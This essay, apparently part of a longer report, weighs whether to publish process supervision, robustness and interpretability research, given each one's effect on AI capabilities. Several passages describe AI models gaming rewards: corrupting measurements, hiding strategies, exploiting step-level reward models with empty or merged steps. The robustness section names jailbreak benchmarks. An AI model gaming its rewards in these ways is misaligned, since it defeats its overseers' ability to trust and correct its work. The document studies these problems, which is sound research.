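Process supervision grades each step of the reasoning behind an answer. Outcome supervision checks only the result, and rubrics grade the finished answer point by point. Researchers argued for process supervision in an essay in April 2022, tested it on school mathematics that November, and tested it on harder problems in May 2023. These are the three decision dates, and each decision was whether to publish. Deployment has no clear date because it is doubtful how widely laboratories adopted the technique.

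### April 2022: an argument without an experiment

The argument comes from *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay by Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. A company that wants an AI system to advise it on product launches, for example, can train the system on profits, and the system then learns to recommend whatever raises recorded profits. Alternatively, a manager can judge each recommendation in advance, using AI tools to help check it, and the company can train the system on those judgements. Ought feared that smarter systems trained on results would eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurements than to do the job.

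Under process supervision, the system gets no reward for secretly falsifying the accounts, because its reward doesn't depend on what the accounts later show. It would have to propose the plan openly and get the manager to approve it. People can also follow what the system does, since it has learned from steps they understood.

Ought also argued that process supervision had an advantage in "differential capabilities". AI was improving fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos. Nobody can collect much outcome data on thirty-year forecasts, AI policy or alignment research, so Ought wanted to train AI for those tasks by supervising the steps.

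Ought said people sometimes asked whether it was working on useful capabilities or on alignment, and it replied that the two were fundamentally tied together. A judge sorting by aim would therefore have found two aims. Anthropic's categories, which came out a year later, require a choice between them. The X-Risk Sheet gives a clearer warning, because its list of general goals includes both planning and prediction. The measured-differential test could not yet be applied, because there was nothing to measure.

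A judge applying MIRI's default would have found little to withhold, even if they shared Soares's presumption of danger, because Ought wrote that the essay contained almost no new ideas. Ought also had a specific safety reason to publish. It thought the field could get locked into outcome-based systems and wanted researchers to develop the alternative before that happened.

The essay also passes the net-benefit test, though mostly because it posed little risk of advancing capabilities. Ought itself expected that developers could almost always score better on any single metric by training the whole system on that metric. In vision and language, more structured systems had already performed worse than systems trained this way. A judge in 2022 would therefore have expected process supervision to carry an alignment tax in the form of lower performance, which makes acceleration unlikely but also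 makes companies less likely to use the method.

### November 2022: school mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. The DeepMind team used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers.

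The researchers measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which the reasoning contains at least one wrong step. For example, a model asked how many face masks a man uses in two days reached the right answer, 12, after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The researchers cared about trace error for safety because a program can catch a wrong answer, but a person has to read the reasoning to catch a mistake like that.

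For the outcome-based method, the model made 96 attempts at each problem and trained on those that reached the right answer. For the process-based method, it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. At test time, each model again made 96 attempts, and the researchers selected one by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model.

They trained two kinds of reward model. The outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the attempt would end in the right answer. For the step-level reward model, people read 1,560 solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. The steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, and the model learned to predict these labels.

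| Training | Selection among 96 attempts | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people's solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating people's solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating people's solutions | Step-level reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

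Imitating people's steps made little difference to the answers but greatly improved the reasoning. The choice of reward model mattered less. The outcome reward model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that a model can recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. In reinforcement learning, the outcome reward model did as well as the step-level one, with final-answer error rates of 12.7% and 12.9% respectively.

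This experiment suits the measured-differential test unusually well because it scores safety and capability separately. Without a reward model, process-based training lowered the trace error by 8.4 points and the final-answer error by only 1.2. Rewarding the human-imitating model for right answers lowered its final-answer error from 22.3% to 20.2% but didn't improve its reasoning. Its trace error went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change within the noise. A judge could count most of the 8.4 points as differential progress and, on a lenient reading of "almost no effect", also pass the method under the minimal-externalities rule.

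The error estimates are uncertain because people checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 11.4% estimate falls to 4.8% if both raters must see an error and rises to 18.0% if one is enough. The verdict also covers only the comparison of process supervision with outcome supervision. The paper's methods together cut the best published final-answer error on GSM8K from 16.8% to 12.7%, so a judge who assessed the whole paper would have failed it under the strict rule.

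Classified by its aim, the work is alignment science if the judge emphasises the comparison, or alignment capabilities if the judge emphasises the new reward model, and neither category is capabilities research. MIRI's wording allows publication because evidence that outcome training can teach bad reasoning has an obvious safety use. Soares's presumption again counts against publication.

A company would probably have been more interested in the finding that rewarding final answers gave nearly the same accuracy with far less labelling, because a final answer takes one to four tokens (short pieces of text) and a written solution takes hundreds. A judge worried about capabilities should therefore have examined the outcome-based comparison method at least as closely as process supervision.

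The paper comfortably passes the net-benefit test, since it offered useful safety evidence and little reason to expect step-level rewards to accelerate capabilities. The safety gain should still be discounted, because Uesato and colleagues warned that wrong reasoning seldom leads to a right answer in mathematics, whereas manipulating users may well raise their satisfaction ratings. They also warned that a model's written steps may not show how the network reached its answer.

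### May 2023: harder problems and a negative tax

In March 2023, between the two experiments, Anthropic wrote that process-oriented learning might be the best way to make AI systems safe and transparent, even ones slightly more capable than people. It compared the idea to learning from a coach who corrects your technique and doesn't much mind whether you win during practice. Its reasons resembled Ought's. Experts would understand each step because the system had to justify it to them, the system would earn no reward for succeeding in ways people couldn't understand, and people could penalise individual steps towards deception or gathering resources. Anthropic said this answered many safety concerns "at least on a conceptual level". It also wanted to find out what goes wrong when developers mix process-based and outcome-based training.

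OpenAI published its experiment, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), on 31 May. It used MATH, a set of much harder problems, and models built from GPT-4 before any RLHF. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly gave labellers solutions that the current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, since the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller test, a similar selection method made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

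The reward model learned to predict the label after each step. To score a whole solution, the researchers multiplied the probabilities that each step was acceptable:

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

A solution with three steps rated 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6 scores about 0.51. One with four steps rated 0.9 each scores about 0.66, so the system would choose it. Multiplying the ratings puts longer solutions at a slight disadvantage, but the other scoring rules the researchers tried gave almost the same results.

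The step-level reward model chose among 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems and picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of them. Another test used 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams that the model could not have seen in pretraining. With 100 attempts per question, the step-level model scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

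The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this wasn't a clean comparison. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with small models trained on identical solutions, using the large step-level model in place of human labellers. Process supervision still did clearly better at every amount of data. They thought this was because a label on the first wrong step shows where a solution failed, which a wrong final answer doesn't. They suggested that DeepMind found a near-tie because a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

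The model that wrote the solutions stayed the same throughout the experiment, and the reward model only chose among its finished attempts, so the experiment didn't test training a model to reason. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), makes this unclear by describing a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". The researchers called reinforcement learning a natural next step but deliberately left it out.

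This paper clearly fails the minimal-externalities rule. Its score is the share of mathematics problems the system solves, and Hendrycks and Mazeika count reasoning on typical problems as a general capability. On the recent exams, that score was 9.1 points higher with process supervision than with outcome supervision. The paper can't pass the looser standard either, because it has no separate safety score to compare with the gain. Lightman and colleagues regarded accuracy as evidence of a more reliable reward model, which matters for safety, but then the same number measures both safety and capability. They could have measured safety separately by asking people to look for wrong steps in the chosen solutions that reached the right answer, as Uesato and colleagues had done.

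At the time, a commenter on a LessWrong post also titled *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* objected that the experiments were about capabilities and related to safety only by analogy.

OpenAI presented the same gain as good news. Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax", and the announcement added "at least in the math domain". OpenAI thought this could encourage companies to adopt the method, so its main argument that the method would be used relies on the same gain that makes process supervision fail the strict rule.

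The claim needs qualifying even for mathematics. Leike, who co-wrote the paper, distinguishes a performance tax from a development tax. Process supervision had a negative performance tax but a positive development tax, because OpenAI had to pay people to label 800,000 steps, whereas a program can check final answers almost for free.

Judged by its aim, the project fits most naturally under alignment capabilities, because the researchers wanted reliable reward models and reasoning that people endorsed. The size of the mathematical gain doesn't affect that. Some judges would still have called it capabilities research, because the researchers also set out to beat the best existing results on MATH. The usual verdict by aim therefore contradicts the strict rule.

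MIRI's default gives its usual divided answer, but this release included a dataset. OpenAI published all the step labels and said it hoped they would encourage alignment research, which is a specific safety purpose. The labels would also have saved a competitor the cost of labelling, so a judge who presumed danger could have allowed the paper but withheld the labels.

The result of the net-benefit test depends on what process supervision would replace. If laboratories used it instead of outcome training, the safety gain could be large. If they used both, models could still learn to exploit the outcome measure, and the gain would be much smaller. Suppose that publishing brings powerful AI forward by two weeks, and saves the safety field 20 weeks of work if process supervision replaces outcome training but none otherwise. With Christiano's X at 1, the paper passes if the chance of replacement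 is above 10%. With X at 5, the chance must be above 50%. In May 2023, Anthropic's endorsement was a reason for optimism about replacement, though Ought's account of how outcome-based systems usually win was a reason for doubt. A judge who put little weight on acceleration would have published regardless of what the strict rule required.

### How laboratories came to train reasoning models

Judges at all three dates would have assumed that step-level rewards might become an important way to train models. The clearest evidence against this assumption is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on a hard mathematics competition.

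DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A simple rule checked whether the final answer was right, or a program ran the code against test cases, and the model earned a further reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the correct places. DeepSeek then compared each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

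Leaving aside the reward for format, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 each, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every step of a correct attempt more likely, including any bad ones. With this method, R1-Zero's accuracy on the competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

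DeepSeek had tried step-level reward models early in the project and dropped them. It had trouble defining a single step in general reasoning and telling whether a step was correct. Automatic labels could be poor, and human labels were too slow to collect at scale. The model being trained also learned to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model to prevent this took extra computing power. DeepSeek still found such models good at picking the best of several answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested. It also cautioned that its failure didn't prove the approach unworkable.

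The exploitation can be crude. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes models that learned to produce thinking steps without solving the problem. When the reward was calculated differently, a model learned to write its whole answer as one step, which defeats the purpose of grading steps. Adding a reward for the right final answer helped, though training still collapsed in one run that doubled the weight on the step-level rewards.

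Later work mostly confirms that outcome rewards dominate. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) both say that most reinforcement learning for reasoning relies on them, but *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes the field as moving from judging final answers to judging steps. Both accounts can be partly right, since many researchers study step-level reward models even if few large training runs depend on them. Step-level rewards may also have contributed to o1, whose training OpenAI hasn't described in detail.

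Researchers now mostly treat step-level rewards as an addition to outcome rewards. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) tested mixtures of the two in a controlled experiment. Models rewarded only for final answers became worse than before training at abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation for some evidence). Giving 20% of the reward weight to matching the correct steps restored this ability, and deductive reasoning improved most at 80%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes R1's success without step-level rewards to tasks whose answers a program can check, and suggests that outcome rewards alone may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing. Uesato and colleagues gave similar advice in 2022, recommending outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback elsewhere.

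### A warning about the wrong method

A judge who applied the strict rule in May 2023 would have been right that process supervision improves mathematical results, because it had already done so. But the warning would have been mostly wrong about what would drive the next advance, at least for models whose training is public. That advance came from a competing method, outcome-based reinforcement learning. Nobody would have applied the rule to that method, since few people considered it safety research.

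The warning had some basis. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) notes that before R1, researchers widely studied step-level rewards as a way to improve reasoning. Some of that interest may have contributed to the development of reasoning models, though DeepSeek's account doesn't credit step-level rewards for R1's training. Blocking the 2023 paper would probably have delayed outcome-based training very little, and would have deprived safety researchers of the labels and the evidence that process supervision can compete.

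Process supervision has mostly not produced the hoped-for safety benefit either, because companies didn't switch to it. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, the kind of problem advocates of process supervision had worried about. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly. Making the reasoning readable therefore had a small positive alignment tax, whereas OpenAI had reported a negative one for process supervision.

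Seven weeks after OpenAI's paper, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes wrote in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* that the alignment tax "might be zero or negative right now" but predicted that it would become very high for advanced systems. He reasoned that a system trained only to make its next step look good would have no incentive to make the whole project succeed. Byrnes wrote too late to affect the 2023 verdict, and he was discussing systems that carry out long projects rather than ones that select mathematics solutions. But a judge could have drawn a similar warning from Ought's essay and treated the negative tax as a result for current models only.

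Much of the later work on step-level rewards has also dropped the human judgement that the safety argument relied on. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one such method, Math-Shepherd, which has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and scores the step by how often the final answer is right. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed, the step gets a high score, even if no person could explain why it works. LeanPRM itself gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, so they do at least establish that a step is valid. Both methods are cheaper than human labelling and may well make models better at mathematics. But Math-Shepherd rewards a step for leading to the right answer, so the reward again depends on the outcome, and the method loses the protection against hidden strategies that Ought had wanted.

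## Safety work that serves as a comparison: robustness and interpretability

People argue about RLHF, constitutional AI and process supervision because each seemed to make models better at ordinary tasks. The three are a poor sample for judging the tests, since a rule that flagged all alignment research as a risk would flag them too.

A test's warning is informative only if harmless work gets it less often than harmful work. Suppose one alignment project in ten greatly advances capabilities. If a test flags every project, a flagged project still has a one-in-ten chance of being one of these. If a test flags all ten such projects in a hundred but only 18 of the other 90, the chance rises to 10 in 28, or about 36%. Finding out how often a test flags the other projects requires trying it on safety work whose effects on capabilities were small or doubtful. Adversarial robustness and mechanistic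 interpretability are the two obvious fields to try.

### Robustness and accuracy

Adversarial robustness research tries to make models harder to trick. An attacker can make a classifier mistake a cat for a lorry by changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for people to notice. The best-known defence, adversarial training, produces such pictures during training and teaches the model to label them correctly.

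In his 2022 survey of open problems, Hendrycks wrote that almost none of the field's methods for image classifiers improved accuracy on ordinary pictures, and that adversarial training made it dramatically worse. He made an exception for text, where training on difficult examples that people write by hand to fool a language model did seem to improve general capabilities.

He also thought that general progress barely helped robustness. Two years later, Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks, found that this depends on the benchmark. They correlated robustness scores with general capability, which they measured for vision models by ImageNet accuracy.

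| Benchmark | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Standard language questions with typos, swapped words and paraphrases | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger versions of the same changes | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | 1,405 prompt templates that people wrote to get around refusals | −31.4% |
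| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model writes and refines | −42.8% |
| GCG | Strings of characters that an algorithm finds to break refusals | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| PGD | Photographs with tiny changes computed to cause mistakes | −41.8% |

The changes in AdvGLUE made little difference. The ordinary questions it was built from already had a correlation of 61.7%, so the benchmark mostly measures how good a model is at the original task. Ren and colleagues think the older benchmarks may have measured something separate in earlier models but stopped doing so as models improved.

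They describe the split as one between static benchmarks and dynamic attacks, but their own data fit this only loosely. The 1,405 human templates are a fixed set, and none of the three kinds of jailbreak was tailored to the model under test. The definition of success probably matters more. Passing ANLI means answering hard questions correctly, which stronger models do more often, whereas a model can withstand a jailbreak by refusing a harmful request, which takes little skill. This doesn't explain the PGD result, because there the classifier does have to give the right label. The negative figure for PGD fits Hendrycks's observation that defences reduce accuracy.

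So the 2022 claim about methods and the 2024 finding about benchmarks are compatible. A larger model will score better on ANLI without any robustness research, and a new defence against PGD may still not raise ordinary accuracy.

### How the tests classify robustness

The choice of robustness benchmark doesn't matter under the minimal-externalities rule, which depends only on the effect on general capabilities. Adversarial training for image classifiers passes easily because it lowers accuracy. Training on hand-written text examples fails if Hendrycks was right that it improves general capabilities.

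The looser standard does depend on the benchmark, because it compares the safety gain with what general progress would have brought. If a team measures its progress on ANLI, a judge has to subtract the large part of the gain that any stronger model would have made. If the team uses GCG, there is nothing to subtract, because stronger models tended to do slightly worse. The same method could therefore fail on ANLI and pass on GCG. Plausible arguments don't settle the matter, since Ren and colleagues list some for both conclusions, such as that resistance to poison doesn't make a person more intelligent, and that a more robust model must have learned to generalise better.

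Sorting research by aim puts robustness in the same category as RLHF, because Anthropic counts training methods that make models more robust as alignment capabilities. Someone judging adversarial training by this category alone would expect it to have side effects like those of RLHF.

MIRI's wording allows researchers to publish a defence such as adversarial training, because it has a specific safety benefit. Under Soares's presumption of danger, a judge would normally withhold it, though adversarial training resembles interval arithmetic, which Soares gives as an example of harmless work. Both have a visible drawback that people accept only for the sake of reliability.

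Robustness does well on the net-benefit test for most values of X, the weight given to the harm of acceleration. Christiano objected that defences that work in practice also make products more valuable. In 2022 the defences reduced accuracy, which limited this effect. Hendrycks noted that researchers were gradually reducing the loss. If they succeed, companies will have more reason to adopt the defences, and the commercial effect will grow.

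### Interpretability and the H3 architecture

Mechanistic interpretability usually studies a finished model without changing it, so it has no direct effect on that model's capabilities. Such work can advance capabilities only if someone uses what they learn about how a network works to build a better one.

Hendrycks wrote in the 2022 survey that insights from such research had not helped anyone improve models and that the field was having no impact on capabilities research. He excluded some work that others might include, such as studies of how capabilities grow with scale, which he accepted could have externalities. After ChatGPT's release, he told Christiano that he could not name a state-of-the-art model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability. Christiano thought the externalities were often far from zero, especially for work that shows what models are doing internally.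 Another participant cited *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) as an example. The paper introduced a network layer called H3.

H3 is an alternative to attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, so attention takes a lot of computation on long documents. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the earlier text, but they had been worse at language, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

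They took their diagnosis from interpretability. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had found that transformers contain induction heads, components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Olsson's team argued that this ability accounts for most of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Fu and colleagues turned the idea into two small tests:

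- **Induction head:** a special symbol appears once in a string of letters and again at the end, and the model has to recall the letter that followed it the first time.
- **Associative recall:** the model reads pairs such as *a* 2, *c* 4, *b* 3, *d* 1, then sees *a* again and has to answer 2.

Small models with attention scored 100% on both tasks. Two existing state space models scored 36% and 7% on the first task and 86% and 78% on the second. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular token and to compare tokens across the text, so they designed H3 to do both. One part of the H3 layer keeps the previous token available, and multiplying its output by the current input lets a value into memory only when the right key came just before it. A second part stores the value, and another multiplication releases it when the key reappears.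 H3 scored 100% on the first task and 99.8% on the second.

The improvement carried over to real text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Model with about 125 million parameters | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|
| Older state space models | 24.9 and 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Older state space model with two attention layers | 19.8 |
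| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 alone closed most of the gap with the transformer, partly because of interpretability work. But it beat the transformer only after the researchers put two attention layers back, and an older state space model with two attention layers did almost as well. Nearly all the advantage over transformers therefore came from mixing the two kinds of layer. On a set of language-understanding tests in which the models were given no examples, the small pure H3 model averaged 40.4, compared with 53.9 for the mixed version and just over 50 for transformers of the same size.

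Other parts of the paper had different origins. Fu and colleagues credit the associative recall task to a 2016 paper on neural network memory, and they loosely based the layer's structure on linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation. They made training faster by fitting the calculations to how graphics processors handle memory. The mixed model generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer because state space models don't need to reread the whole text for each new token.

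H3 contradicts Hendrycks's broader claim that interpretability had no impact on capabilities research, though that claim may have been true when he made it some months earlier. It doesn't quite contradict what he told Christiano, since its largest version had 2.7 billion parameters and was not a state-of-the-art model. The team behind Hyena, a later architecture that built on H3, also thanked interpretability researchers for inspiration. Such designs can affect capabilities through their successors even if they don't replace the transformer, which people on the alignment forums doubted in 2023 that they would.

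None of the tests would have measured this effect in the induction-heads research. Olsson's team could have run every capability benchmark on its models before and after the analysis and found no change, because the gain appeared only when another group, with a different aim, designed a new layer.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

The H3 paper helped prompt a debate in spring 2023 about publishing this kind of work. Soares argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that researchers should keep their findings private once these could significantly advance capabilities. He suggested a network of people across organisations who would share results freely and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. But he guessed that the field was not yet close to such findings, and he thought secrecy would hinder its growth.

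This default is more permissive than MIRI's presumption of danger, because Soares was willing to leave interpretability work public until it started to look dangerous. He expected that it eventually would, because he thought the field would come across serious capability improvements before it succeeded enough to make a real difference to safety.

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (April 2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed criteria for judging individual projects. They wrote that a project could advance capabilities by directly producing a better model, by giving somebody else an idea, as with H3, or by providing tools that help engineers find faults faster. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable, and of only two capabilities papers that interpretability had motivated.

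They recommended judging each project by how much it helps alignment compared with capabilities, and choosing its audience accordingly. They thought fundamental insights into how networks work carry the most risk, because these can change how people design or train models. Methods for detecting whether a network represents some concept carry less risk, and finding another circuit of a familiar kind carries very little. They advised researchers to show risky work to a few trusted people first, and to ask a more senior researcher when unsure. Researchers could post safer work on an alignment forum, where most readers care about safety, or submit it to a conference, where most don't.

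This is in effect the net-benefit test with several degrees of withholding, and it gives a judge more guidance than MIRI did. It still doesn't settle how to classify the induction-heads paper. One judge could call it a fundamental insight because it offers a general explanation of in-context learning, and another could call it the discovery of a circuit.

Hobbhahn and Chan also warned against assuming that future research will be harmless because past research was. They expected a few findings to have most of the impact, so five harmless papers would be little guide to the effects of a sixth that contained a major discovery. And interpretability might have done little for capabilities only because it wasn't yet good enough to be of much use for any purpose.

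The people who answered them disagreed about that last point. One argued that publishing almost always helps safety relatively more, because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. Another expected understanding networks to help alignment and capabilities about equally, because someone who could read a network well enough to rewrite its algorithm by hand could probably also improve it. He doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights would favour safety, and thought it might take years after publication to find out.

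Two of them tried to turn the question into a bet. They considered asking good machine-learning engineers to name the ten best things to read to improve at the job, then checking whether the answers included any of Olah's interpretability articles. One offered even odds that none would appear, and the other would bet that one would only at two to one in his favour. Such a survey would be an inexpensive way to measure influence that benchmarks miss, though it would show what engineers find instructive rather than what speeds them up.

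Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought the choice of project mattered more than the rules for publishing it. He suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He thought indirect effects were too hard to track, and feared that trying to track them would paralyse people. His test is easier to apply than the full net-benefit test, but the induction-heads paper would have passed it because the paper's effect was indirect.

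Secrecy would also do more harm if interpretability advances through better tools rather than single insights. Another forum member compared the tools to early cars and open-source software, which improved because thousands of people used them and made small changes. He would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

### Evidence from later work

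Whether interpretability has since improved models depends partly on how the term is defined. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts says that long study of how attention behaves has led to numerous fundamental improvements. This includes work on attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of a model's attention for no obvious reason. Potts counts this work as interpretability, though he admits that much of it was informal and relied on intuition and trial and error, unlike most of what interpretability researchers publish. Under Hendrycks's narrower definition, some of it would probably be general research on how networks behave. People can therefore disagree about whether the same improvements are a capability externality or ordinary capabilities research.

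Some researchers now build interpretability into training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a method from the company Guide Labs for training a model to predict text and to organise its internal representations around concepts people can understand. The company's 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, is competitive with open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Adebayo also found that the representations became easier to interpret as models grew.

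Steerling-8B's saving in computation is good evidence against a large alignment tax, but weaker evidence that interpretability makes models more capable. Other developers' models differ from Steerling-8B in many ways, any of which could account for the saving. Isolating the effect would require training two models that differ only in the interpretability requirement. If the interpretable model needed less computation to reach the same ability, the method would fail the minimal-externalities rule.

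Other projects use interpretability to decide what a model learns. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) takes signals from inside a model and uses them as rewards on open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) applies interpretability to the data and the learning signal in the later stages of training. Nanda anticipated such work in 2023, saying that interpretability-assisted RLHF could easily boost both capabilities and alignment. Because these methods change the model, their design no longer guarantees that they pass the strict rule, and a judge has to measure their effects, as with RLHF.

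### Counting the verdicts

The table compares the verdicts on the three disputed techniques with those on typical robustness and interpretability work from around 2022. At that time, robustness researchers typically developed defences for image classifiers, and interpretability researchers typically analysed finished models.

| Test | RLHF, constitutional AI, process supervision | Robustness | Interpretability |
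|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's wording, read literally | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| MIRI's rule with the presumption of danger | Mostly withhold | Withhold, unless lost accuracy counts as proof of harmlessness | Withhold |
| Sorting by aim | Alignment capabilities | Alignment capabilities | Alignment science |
| Minimal-externalities rule | Large-model RLHF and the 2023 process-supervision paper fail; constitutional AI passes provisionally | Passes | Passes |
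| Net benefit, low X | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Net benefit, high X | Reject or doubtful | Accept | Accept, with less confidence after H3 |

Every project gets the same verdict under MIRI's literal wording or the net-benefit test with a low X, and nearly every project does under the presumption of danger. Sorting by aim separates interpretability from the disputed techniques but doesn't separate robustness from them. The net-benefit test with a high X can separate both fields from those techniques, but only because the judge has already forecast that the two fields will cause little acceleration.

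The minimal-externalities rule does best, since it separates robustness and interpretability from RLHF and process supervision based on measurements or the design of the work. It gets constitutional AI wrong, because it gave a provisional pass without accounting for how much AI feedback would reduce the cost of training. If process supervision counts as a technique that advanced capabilities, the rule is right in four cases out of five. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 19% of the time (6 in 32). If process supervision doesn't count, because the main advance in reasoning came from rewarding final answers, the rule is right in only three cases, and coin tosses would do at least as well half the time.

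Even a count of five overstates the evidence. Constitutional AI grew out of RLHF, so the two are not independent. Robustness and interpretability are whole fields, in which individual projects can get different verdicts. Hendrycks was already using robustness as an example of research with few side effects when he and Mazeika proposed the rule, so the rule's success on robustness was hardly a prediction.
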